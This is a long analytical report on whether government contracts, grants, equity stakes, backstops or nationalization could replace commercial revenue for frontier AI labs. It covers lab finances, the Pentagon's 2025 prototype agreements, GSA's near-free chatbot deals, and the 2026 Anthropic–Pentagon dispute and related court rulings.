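# Government Contracts and State Funding as Substitutes for Commercial AI Revenue

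## What leading AI labs spend, who pays now, and what forms state money takes

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The two largest independent ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose other businesses can cover its costs. Training and running these models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which the labs pay for with money from customers, investors and lenders. Governments already buy some of what the labs sell. They could also provide computing capacity, buy shares, guarantee debts or take over a lab. Whether this support could replace revenue from commercial customers depends on how much the labs spend and what the money has to buy.

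### Revenue, investment and debt

A lab has four big costs. Training is the long computing run that produces a model. Research experiments are the many smaller runs that test ideas, most of which never reach a product. Serving is the computing needed to answer customers' requests, so it grows with sales. The fourth cost is salaries, a good part of which labs pay in shares.

Revenue is what customers pay for a service, and the lab owes them nothing more once it has provided that service. Investors give the lab money in exchange for shares. The lab never has to pay them back, but they own part of its future profits and sometimes get a vote. The lab must repay lenders with interest whether or not it does well. Anthropic has also used convertible notes, which start as loans and turn into shares.

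In practice, a lab's revenue first covers the cost of serving its customers, and the rest goes to training, experiments and salaries. Investors and lenders cover what revenue does not. A lab that lost all its customers would no longer have to pay to serve them, so a government would not have to replace its revenue dollar for dollar. But the government would take on the computing contracts that the lab had signed in the hope of having those customers.

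### The latest accounts

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion the quarter before and $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to the amended prospectus it filed on November 2 (reported in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It had an operating loss of $567 million, after a $974 million profit in the second quarter. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented under short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a program that matches donations.

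Those two items make up two fifths of the quarter's operating expenses, which totaled $17.5 billion according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company's adjusted figures, which exclude the donation charge and stock pay, show a margin of 15%, or about $2.5 billion. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss is a non-cash accounting charge, recorded because the book value of Anthropic's convertible notes rose with the company's value.

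The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the original October filing that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it on hand, and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. So customers have paid for most of what Anthropic has done so far, and most of the investors' money is left for future costs.

OpenAI does not publish accounts, so outsiders' figures come from a call with investors on November 10. Quarterly revenue reached $10 billion for the first time in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). Together,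 the revenue and loss imply costs of about $20.9 billion for the quarter, of which customers covered a little under half.

OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss is an adjusted figure that omits $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. With stock pay included, the loss is $13.5 billion. The article also warns that an operating loss is not the same as the cash a company burns.

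The two revenue figures are not directly comparable either. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts the full value of sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through some partners. The gap between Anthropic's $17 billion and OpenAI's $10 billion would probably shrink if both used the same method, though nobody has published by how much.

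### Promises to spend

The labs have promised to spend far more than they have spent so far. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion for Google's cloud business. Rijo says the commitments cover the next two decades, though this is his own summary and not a payment schedule from the filing. Spread evenly over twenty years, they would come to about $45 billion a year, compared with revenue now running at $68 billion a year, but the payments are unlikely to be even. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

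Commitments on this scale work much like debt. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic has to pay its suppliers for years, while its customers can leave at any time. If demand slowed, its bills would stay the same and its margin would shrink. This is probably the best reason to consider state money, since a government that signed a ten-year contract would be worth more to a lab than a business customer paying the same amount month by month.

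The closest figure for OpenAI is a spending target, which is easier to cut than a contract. In February, the company told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion in total on computing by 2030, according to *OpenAI即将完成300亿美元融资，估值1.25万亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting.

### Who is putting up the capital

Anthropic's last private funding round raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*). It went public six months later, pricing its shares at $83 on November 18. Anthropic itself sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares on offer, raising $79.4 billion before the banks' fees (Anthropic, 2026). The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day (ABC15, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). It was the largest stock offering ever, ahead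 of SpaceX's (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Together with the IPO proceeds, this can cover about a quarter of its commitments without further revenue.

OpenAI filed draft papers for a stock market listing confidentially in June but has put off the listing until 2027. It is now raising up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) names the investment firm Coatue and backers from the United Arab Emirates as lead investors, and describes the round as a bridge to the listing. The company had collected $15 billion of it by November 12, according to *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). The full $30 billion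 would cover less than nine months of losses at the latest rate.

### How much already comes from governments

There is no good public figure for the share of AI labs' revenue that comes from governments. According to press reports, the figures OpenAI gave its investors split revenue about evenly between businesses and consumers, with no separate line for public bodies. Reports on Anthropic's filing group its customers by how much they paid. More than 11,900 paid $100,000 or more over the past year, and about 250 paid over $10 million, but either group could include government bodies as well as companies.

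Anthropic's recent growth is some indirect evidence that it did not depend on federal business. In February President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon later named the company a security risk (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic's revenue still rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of the year to more than three times that in the third. This does not prove that its federal revenue was tiny, because a company growing so fast could lose a few hundred million dollars of business without a noticeable change in its totals. The Pentagon's best-known awards, from 2025, had a ceiling of $200 million per lab, slightly more than one day of Anthropic's current sales.

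Anthropic seems more worried about how its other customers will react. It warned investors that the dispute could lead those customers to delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

### The forms state money can take

The ordinary form of state money is a purchase, in which an agency pays to use a model and the lab books the payment as revenue. US agencies often buy through an "other transaction agreement", a contract that is exempt from most federal procurement rules and frequently used for prototypes. Announcements tend to give the contract ceiling, the most the government may pay. The obligation, the amount it has legally committed to pay, can be far lower.

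A grant pays for research. The recipient must do the work and some reporting on it, but doesn't have to deliver a product. Universities depend on grants. For a frontier lab, grants would suit experiments, or safety research that no customer will pay for, better than day-to-day business operations.

Governments can also provide computing time through public compute programs, which buy, build or subsidize AI computing capacity and let researchers or companies use it. This directly reduces a lab's largest expense if the state's machines are big enough for frontier training and available when the lab needs them.

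A state that buys shares in a lab gets an equity stake, meaning part ownership, with or without votes. Some states do this through a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that the state owns. The lab receives the money once, and at present prices even a large investment buys a small stake. A government that provided all of OpenAI's $30 billion round would own about 2.3% of the company. Shares also don't always bring control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company of its founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, and a separate trust can choose most of the board. The founders' company could outvote a state on those matters even if the state bought every share in the public offering.

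A backstop is a government's promise to cover a company's debts or losses if the company cannot. The state may never have to pay, and the lab may never receive any money, but lenders and data-center builders will accept lower returns from a borrower with government backing. For a company with $895 billion of commitments, that could be worth more than a large contract. Taxpayers carry the risk of the slump in demand that Kahn describes.

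The last form is nationalization, which transfers a company's ownership or control to the state. The state must then cover the payroll and computing contracts, as well as any compensation to shareholders. Anthropic lists nationalization among the risks in its prospectus.

### Four tests

The same four questions apply to every one of these routes, and the accounts above give something to measure the answers against.

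This report measures the size of state funding by how much money reaches the lab, using payments or obligations where they are known and funding ceilings only where no better figure exists. It compares that amount with quarterly spending of $17.5 billion at Anthropic and about $21 billion at OpenAI. To match Anthropic's current sales, a state would have to provide about $68 billion a year, before accounting for any savings on the cost of serving customers.

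Timing, or how soon the money arrives, matters because a US agency starts drafting its budget well over a year before it can spend the money. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, so a request that looked generous when an official wrote it could be very small next to a lab's revenue by the time Congress passed it.

Duration, or how long the funding lasts, matters because labs now sign computing contracts that run for many years. But Congress approves most defense and research money one year at a time, and a new administration can drop its predecessor's favorite program. A single payment, such as a share purchase, can get a lab through a bad year but does little for later years.

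The state may attach conditions to its money, such as a say over who can use the models and for what, secrecy, board seats, or priority access to computing. Commercial customers make demands too, mostly about price and quality, but a lab that dislikes one customer's terms can find another, which it could not do if a single government paid most of its bills. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, arguing that this would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It could afford to refuse because nearly all of its income came from other sources.

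## The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI labs

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon gave four AI labs near-identical awards, each with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI received the first in June. On July 14 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes and buys AI for the armed forces, added Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic and the Pentagon later fell out over their agreement. The CDAO wanted the labs to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with little supervision, for warfighting, intelligence and office administration (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI's own announcement gave gentler examples, such as helping military families get health care and making sense of purchasing data.

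Within a month, the Pentagon awarded four rival AI labs contracts with the same $200 million ceiling, so the awards are unusually clear evidence of what a government pays a frontier lab. That figure is misleading, though, because of the type of contract.

### How an other transaction agreement works

Other transaction agreements are exempt from most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook that big defense companies employ whole departments to comply with. Software start-ups usually don't have such departments, so the exemption makes it easier for the Pentagon to hire them. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* defines "prototype" broadly to include "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". A lab that adapted an existing model to plan supply deliveries would probably qualify.

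The Pentagon has to meet one of four conditions before it can sign. With AI labs, the easy one to meet is that a "nontraditional defense contractor" does a significant part of the work. This is roughly a company that has not recently held a defense contract subject to the full cost-accounting rules.

The ceiling also determines who must approve the deal. Between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office can approve it with a written finding that this kind of agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, a more senior official must approve it, and the defense committees in Congress must get 30 days' notice. With a ceiling of $200 million, CDAO could sign without that notice.

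The Pentagon then obligates the money in steps. The 2025 awards are "fixed amount" agreements, so a lab gets a set sum for a set piece of work. Normally the Pentagon pays when it accepts a milestone, such as a tool demonstration or a report. If the work costs more than the agreed sum, the lab covers the difference. The four labs compete for further work through task orders, each for a specific job, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*. The Pentagon owes nothing beyond the work it has ordered.

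These agreements attract companies because a successful prototype can lead to a production contract for the same company without a new competition, provided the Pentagon chose the original participants competitively. The law sets no maximum for that contract, but above $100 million, a senior official must find in writing that it is essential to critical national security objectives and must tell Congress at the time.

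### How much the Pentagon has committed

The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), the official daily list of awards, lists each of the three July agreements at $200,000,000, with $1,999,998 obligated on signing. OpenAI's June award had the same initial obligation. The xAI award went to AIQ Phase LLC.

HigherGov's database entry for OpenAI's agreement, number *HQ08832590012*, was last updated on March 31, 2026. By then the Pentagon had moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the total obligation by one dollar. The entries for Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and xAI (*HQ08832590015*) date from August 2025 and show only the initial sums.

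| Lab | Ceiling | Obligated | Date of latest record | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200 million | $1,999,999 | March 2026 | June 2027 |
| Anthropic | $200 million | $1,999,998 | August 2025 | July 2027 |
| Google | $200 million | $1,999,998 | July 2025 | July 2026 (estimate) |
| xAI | $200 million | $1,999,998 | August 2025 | July 2027 |

That is just under $8 million on agreements with a combined ceiling of $800 million, or about 1%. On the public record, the OpenAI award now looks much like the Pentagon's usual big technology contracts, which spread a large headline total over many years and guarantee little of it. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted the award with those contracts when OpenAI won it, and the planned finish in July 2026 did suggest quick spending.

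OpenAI's entry dates from after February 27, 2026, when OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the agreement to cover classified networks. By then the contract covered more work, but its public total had barely changed.

The true amount could still be higher. The Anthropic and xAI records are more than a year old, and public databases generally leave out classified purchases. Some money also reaches the labs indirectly. CDAO's announcement said military users could use commercial models through an Army chat service and through data platforms such as Maven, a targeting and intelligence system built by the software company Palantir. For these platforms, the Pentagon pays the owner, which presumably pays the lab or a cloud company to use the model.

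Anthropic's court filings in its dispute with the Pentagon give a rough idea of the total. The company projected that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk from Defense Department work alone, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of subscriptions and contracts already running. Anthropic had reason to avoid a low figure, because it was trying to show a judge how badly the government had hurt it. Even so, $150 million a year is 75 times what the Pentagon obligated on signing the prototype agreement, so most of Anthropic's defense income must have come from other sources.

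### Ceilings against sales

Anthropic's latest sales rate is about $184 million a day. At that rate, the $2 million that the Pentagon obligated equals about 16 minutes of sales, and the contract's full ceiling equals about 26 hours.

When Anthropic signed in the third quarter of 2025, it sold about $15 million a day, so $200 million was worth about 13 days of revenue. Within a year, the contract's size relative to Anthropic's revenue fell by more than nine tenths, though its terms did not change. OpenAI's contract has also shrunk relative to revenue. Breaking Defense calculated in June 2025 that the ceiling was 2% of OpenAI's yearly revenue of $10 billion, and OpenAI now takes in that much in a quarter.

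The ceiling is just as small relative to costs. Spread over two years, it is $25 million a quarter, about 0.14% of Anthropic's current spending. If defense revenue had reached $500 million in 2026, it would have been about 1.5% of the roughly $33 billion Anthropic took in during the first nine months of the year. A lab would welcome that revenue but could hardly rely on it to fund a training run.

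### What the labs owe beyond software

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of heavily redacted contract documents, which the news site obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The documents show that the Pentagon was buying a good deal of advice along with the software.

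All four agreements have a two-way information-sharing clause. The labs brief officials on how their models perform, how customers use them and what the labs expect from later models, and they comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. Google also agreed to give briefings on the AI tactics of US adversaries and to run seminars on responsible use. In return, the labs may receive test datasets based on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for AI adoption.

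This exchange may be worth more to a lab than the $2 million. A company that has seen how a buyer tests models and what the buyer plans to do next is better placed to win the next contract.

Engineers and policy staff from the labs also take part in tabletop exercises, in which officials and experts talk through a simulated situation and decide what they would do at each stage. In "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", the labs predict what dangers their own next models might bring. According to the contract text, these should help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise".

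Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies should not judge the risks of their own products. She finds their forecasts so far short on evidence and tilted toward dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. The labs do have a conflict of interest, since warning about a frightening foreign model also helps a lab sell its own products. But labs see their models well before outsiders do, so the Pentagon would learn about new capabilities late if it listened only to independent testers. Khlaaf's objection seems a good reason to pay for outside assessments too, but a weaker reason to refuse to hear from the labs.

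Later amendments added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Under the readable terms of OpenAI's February amendment, the company will place its own engineers with the military to help staff set up and use its system. These engineers can be sent as far as the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the contract documents also include a request for models with "minimal refusal rates", which OpenAI and the Pentagon both say was only a draft.

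Skilled people are probably a frontier lab's largest expense in meeting these requirements. The $2 million the Pentagon had obligated would pay for a handful of senior engineers for a year, perhaps fewer, so a lab that met the requirements in earnest could easily spend more. The labs presumably see the difference as the cost of entering the defense market.

The terms give the state fairly little control over the labs. The Intercept mentions no clause that gives the Pentagon shares, a board seat or priority access to computing, though redactions could hide one. A demand over how the military may use the models did cause a rupture, but it arose when the Pentagon sought to extend the agreements.

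### Who gets the federal AI money

The four awards are a small fraction of what Washington spends on AI. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, published by the Brookings Institution, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts on which agencies had obligated $7.2 billion. The contracts' potential value was $91.8 billion, of which the Defense Department accounted for $90.7 billion, or 98.9% by the researchers' calculation. They do not give the department's share of the $7.2 billion.

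These totals cover contracts dated from September 2023 to March 2026, about two and a half years, so obligations averaged a little under $3 billion a year. Anthropic alone spends that much in about fifteen days. If agencies spent the entire $91.8 billion on Anthropic, it would cover the company's costs for about 16 months at the current rate.

The researchers searched for contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. That search would miss a cloud contract through which an agency uses Claude, and it would include a contract for something else that mentions AI in passing. Part of the Pentagon's AI budget also goes to things no chatbot company sells, such as the autonomous "wingman" aircraft in the budget request that Washington Technology describes.

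The May Brookings article reports that obligations rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026, an increase of 966%. A June follow-up by the same three researchers, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), gives the same percentage but a starting point of $355 million. That must be a mistake, because growth from $355 million to $7.2 billion would be more than 1,900%. The May article lists $355 million as the *potential* value of contracts in the 2022 count, so somebody probably copied the wrong figure. *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, the researchers' summary for IBM (Dawson, Denford and Desouza), also uses $675 million.

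Even with the correct baseline, the 2024 and 2026 figures are hard to compare because the 2024 batch of contracts covers about 20 months and the 2026 batch about 30. The 2024 figure may also be a running total, since the June article's count of 961 contracts for that year is the sum of the first two batches, 472 and 489. Federal spending on AI has clearly grown very fast, but these figures don't support a claim as precise as "tenfold in two years."

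Most of the $7.2 billion goes to companies that have sold to the government for years. Dawson and colleagues name Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the firms that dominate total contract value, and no frontier lab is on the list. MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, while ECS Federal, Booz Allen and SAIC mostly sell technology services and consulting. Known obligations to the four labs total about 0.1% of the $7.2 billion.

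This fits how the Pentagon buys technology. It pays a contractor to build and run a whole system, in which the model is one of many components. The contractor becomes the lab's customer and does the tedious work of installation and security approval, but it also holds the contract, keeps the relationship with the military and can replace the model. Palantir, for example, kept its system when Anthropic lost the business of supplying a model for it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, as saying that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago".

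### Chatbots at a dollar

Civilian agencies got their chatbots almost free. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, negotiates one set of prices for all agencies through its OneGov program. In August 2025 it announced a deal offering Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). The following month, xAI offered its Grok models for $0.42 per organization, which GSA (2025) called the lowest price and longest term so far. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* reports that the deal included xAI engineers to help agencies get started, and lists Meta, OpenAI and Google among the other companies that had made their products available.

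These deals brought the labs negligible revenue. The labs were offering discounts to gain trial users, as software companies often do with students. GSA says the OneGov AI agreements expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees and saved the government about $1.4 billion. If "savings" means the difference between normal prices and what agencies paid, the labs gave up about that much at list price. Their actual cost was much lower, since many of those employees would never have bought a subscription and some surely never logged in.

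The trial period is now ending. Under a new agreement that GSA expected to start on October 1, 2026, agencies pay OpenAI by usage, counted in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. They get a 50% discount for 27 months, with no minimum order or spending commitment. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, called paying by use "the next logical step" after letting agencies try the tools.

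OpenAI has now set prices for a service it had been giving away. How much it earns will depend entirely on use. If all 3.5 million employees had a subscription at, say, $20 a month, the total would be $840 million a year before any discount, less than five days of Anthropic's sales. Charging by use could bring in far more per person if agencies start running AI agents all day. For now they seem a long way from that, at least in the military. An official told Vincent that staff can't build agents or connect the models to other software on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal chatbot site, and that a job that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account.

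### Whether small contracts lead to large ones

The best argument for taking the 2025 awards seriously is that they were preliminary and could lead to larger contracts. OpenAI used its award to launch OpenAI for Government, which coordinates its public-sector work, and Breaking Defense read this as a sign that the company expected further contracts. The law lets a successful prototype turn into a production contract without competition. The Pentagon obligated over $16 billion through prototype agreements in fiscal 2024, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress, which is about two thousand times the known obligations to the four labs.

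There are also signs of growth. Domain-b's *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse* reports that Ramasamy told the court that annual recurring revenue from government customers had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology in classified systems. Outsiders cannot tell how large these agreements are. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to the defense secretary that the department had published virtually no details of the contracts (Warren, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026).

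However, prototypes often don't lead to production, and the Pentagon doesn't know how often. GAO found that the department recorded only $2 billion of production agreements of the same flexible type in fiscal 2024, compared with the $16 billion for prototypes. Some prototypes become ordinary procurement contracts, but the department doesn't track those systematically. Both figures cover everything from weapons to software, so they are a poor guide to any one lab's chances of winning a production contract.

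The Pentagon has also decided to buy from several AI companies. Michael told reporters that it had been a mistake to depend on any single model, because the lead in AI changes so often. This is sensible for a buyer, but it means that even a successful prototype probably leads to only a share of the work for a lab, at prices held down by competition, and that the lab could lose that share when a rival's model pulls ahead.

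Even if one lab won a production contract worth $10 billion over ten years, which would be fifty times the 2025 ceiling and a major success by the standards of defense software, the contract would bring in only $1 billion a year. Anthropic now earns that in five or six days. To match Anthropic's current sales of $68 billion a year, the Pentagon would have to spend 340 times the 2025 ceiling each year on one company's models. That is about 7% of a defense budget of nearly a trillion dollars, and more than nine times what Denford and colleagues found all federal agencies had obligated for AI in two and a half years.

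## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over conditions of use

On February 27, 2026, seven months into Anthropic's prototype agreement with the Pentagon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. The government turned to other suppliers, as customers usually do when they disagree over terms, but it also tried to stop others from buying from Anthropic.

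Much of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from the lawsuits that followed. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the evidence in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on August 27, 2026. The government contests her conclusions about its motives but did not dispute most of the facts.

### What Anthropic would not permit

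US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, which it got through Anthropic's partner companies. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects.

Anthropic gave these users looser terms than it gave its ordinary customers. They could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and even to conduct offensive cyber operations. But the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons pick and attack targets without a person deciding.

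Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each ban. He thought Claude was too unreliable to control weapons, given the harm a mistake could do, a judgment that could change as models improve. He objected to surveillance because AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways that existing law does not address. For instance, an agency may lawfully hold thousands of scattered records about a person that no human analyst would have time to piece together, but a model could do this for everyone. If Amodei is right, a promise to obey the law would do little to limit surveillance.

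The bans existed only in the contract. The models ran on systems Anthropic had no access to, so it could not see the military's prompts or block a use it disliked. If the Pentagon had broken the terms, Anthropic could have sued or ended the contract, but only if it had learned of the breach.

### The Pentagon's case for "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" by the military, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic dropped all but two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services, which made the clause a condition of Pentagon money for every lab.

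The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI. Congress makes the laws that limit the armed forces, and the president who commands them answers to voters, while Amodei holds no elected office. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that work without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

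Even if the Pentagon wanted to do neither thing, its officials worried about how Anthropic would use a contractual promise not to do them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief and its negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports linked the episode to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post about the later appeal ruling. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the break that the company did not object to that use.

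Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, later told an appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). This is probably the Pentagon's best argument, because a company that refuses two uses this year could refuse a third next year, and an army can't easily change models in the middle of a war. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

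All of this is a good reason for the Pentagon to switch suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with, but it is much less obviously a reason to treat Anthropic as a security threat.

### Three days' notice

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors, none of whom would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier threatens national security, and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. A lab that depended on the Pentagon for most of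 its income would have had three days to find another source.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump posted his order on social media. He gave the Pentagon and other heavy users six months to phase out Claude and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic.

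Hegseth's order, read literally, would have applied far beyond defense work. Google has its own Pentagon agreement and also rents computing power to Anthropic. If the order had forced Google to choose between the two, Anthropic might have lost a supplier it could not quickly replace, which would have hurt it much more than losing a customer. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to give the order.

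Agencies began carrying out Trump's order within hours. The General Services Administration pulled Claude from its government-wide AI service that Friday, and the federal personnel office blocked it. A State Department official told colleagues to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". By the end of the following week, Treasury staff could no longer use Claude, and the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons had sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

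The Pentagon's formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract wording they were still negotiating, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws, two labels

Hegseth invoked two laws, so Anthropic ended up with two labels and sued in two courts, both on March 9.

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it was concerned that suppliers could plant malicious code or defective parts in military systems. The law lets the defense secretary exclude a company from sensitive national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and explain the decision to Congress.

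The newer law is 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It defines supply-chain risk more broadly, covering the possibility that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. Challenges to its use go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. An early analysis of the case in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found only one publicly reported earlier use of either law, in September 2025. It acknowledged that Claude poses some real concerns about vendor reliability but argued that Hegseth had gone further than the law allows.

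| | § 3252 label | § 4713 label |
|---|---|---|
| Law passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Possible reach | Defense Department contracts | Potentially all federal contracts |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | Set aside, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |
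| What is pending | Further appeals possible | Request for a rehearing by the full court |

### The California ruling

Anthropic asked Judge Lin to strike down the § 3252 label and to stop agencies from carrying out the orders Trump and Hegseth had posted. She provisionally blocked all three measures on March 26. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim but rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

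Lin's central finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, which the First Amendment forbids. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's politics and "arrogance" in the posts that announced the measures. Michael had written in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the label, that the risk grew when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". But the two bans had been in the contract terms for two years, during which the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for secret work and praised its product. Lin found no record of supply-chain concerns before the dispute became public.

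Lin also found little support for the government's technical claims. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it and that the military tests every new version before using it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin pointed out that many suppliers of defense software could do the same.

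The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth relied on Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

Lin's ruling removed the penalties but did not restore Anthropic's business with the Pentagon. She stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI suppliers and to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. A lab in a dispute like this can therefore win in court and still not recover the government income it lost.

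### The appeals court ruling

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the § 4713 label while it considered the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the military buys AI during the war with Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

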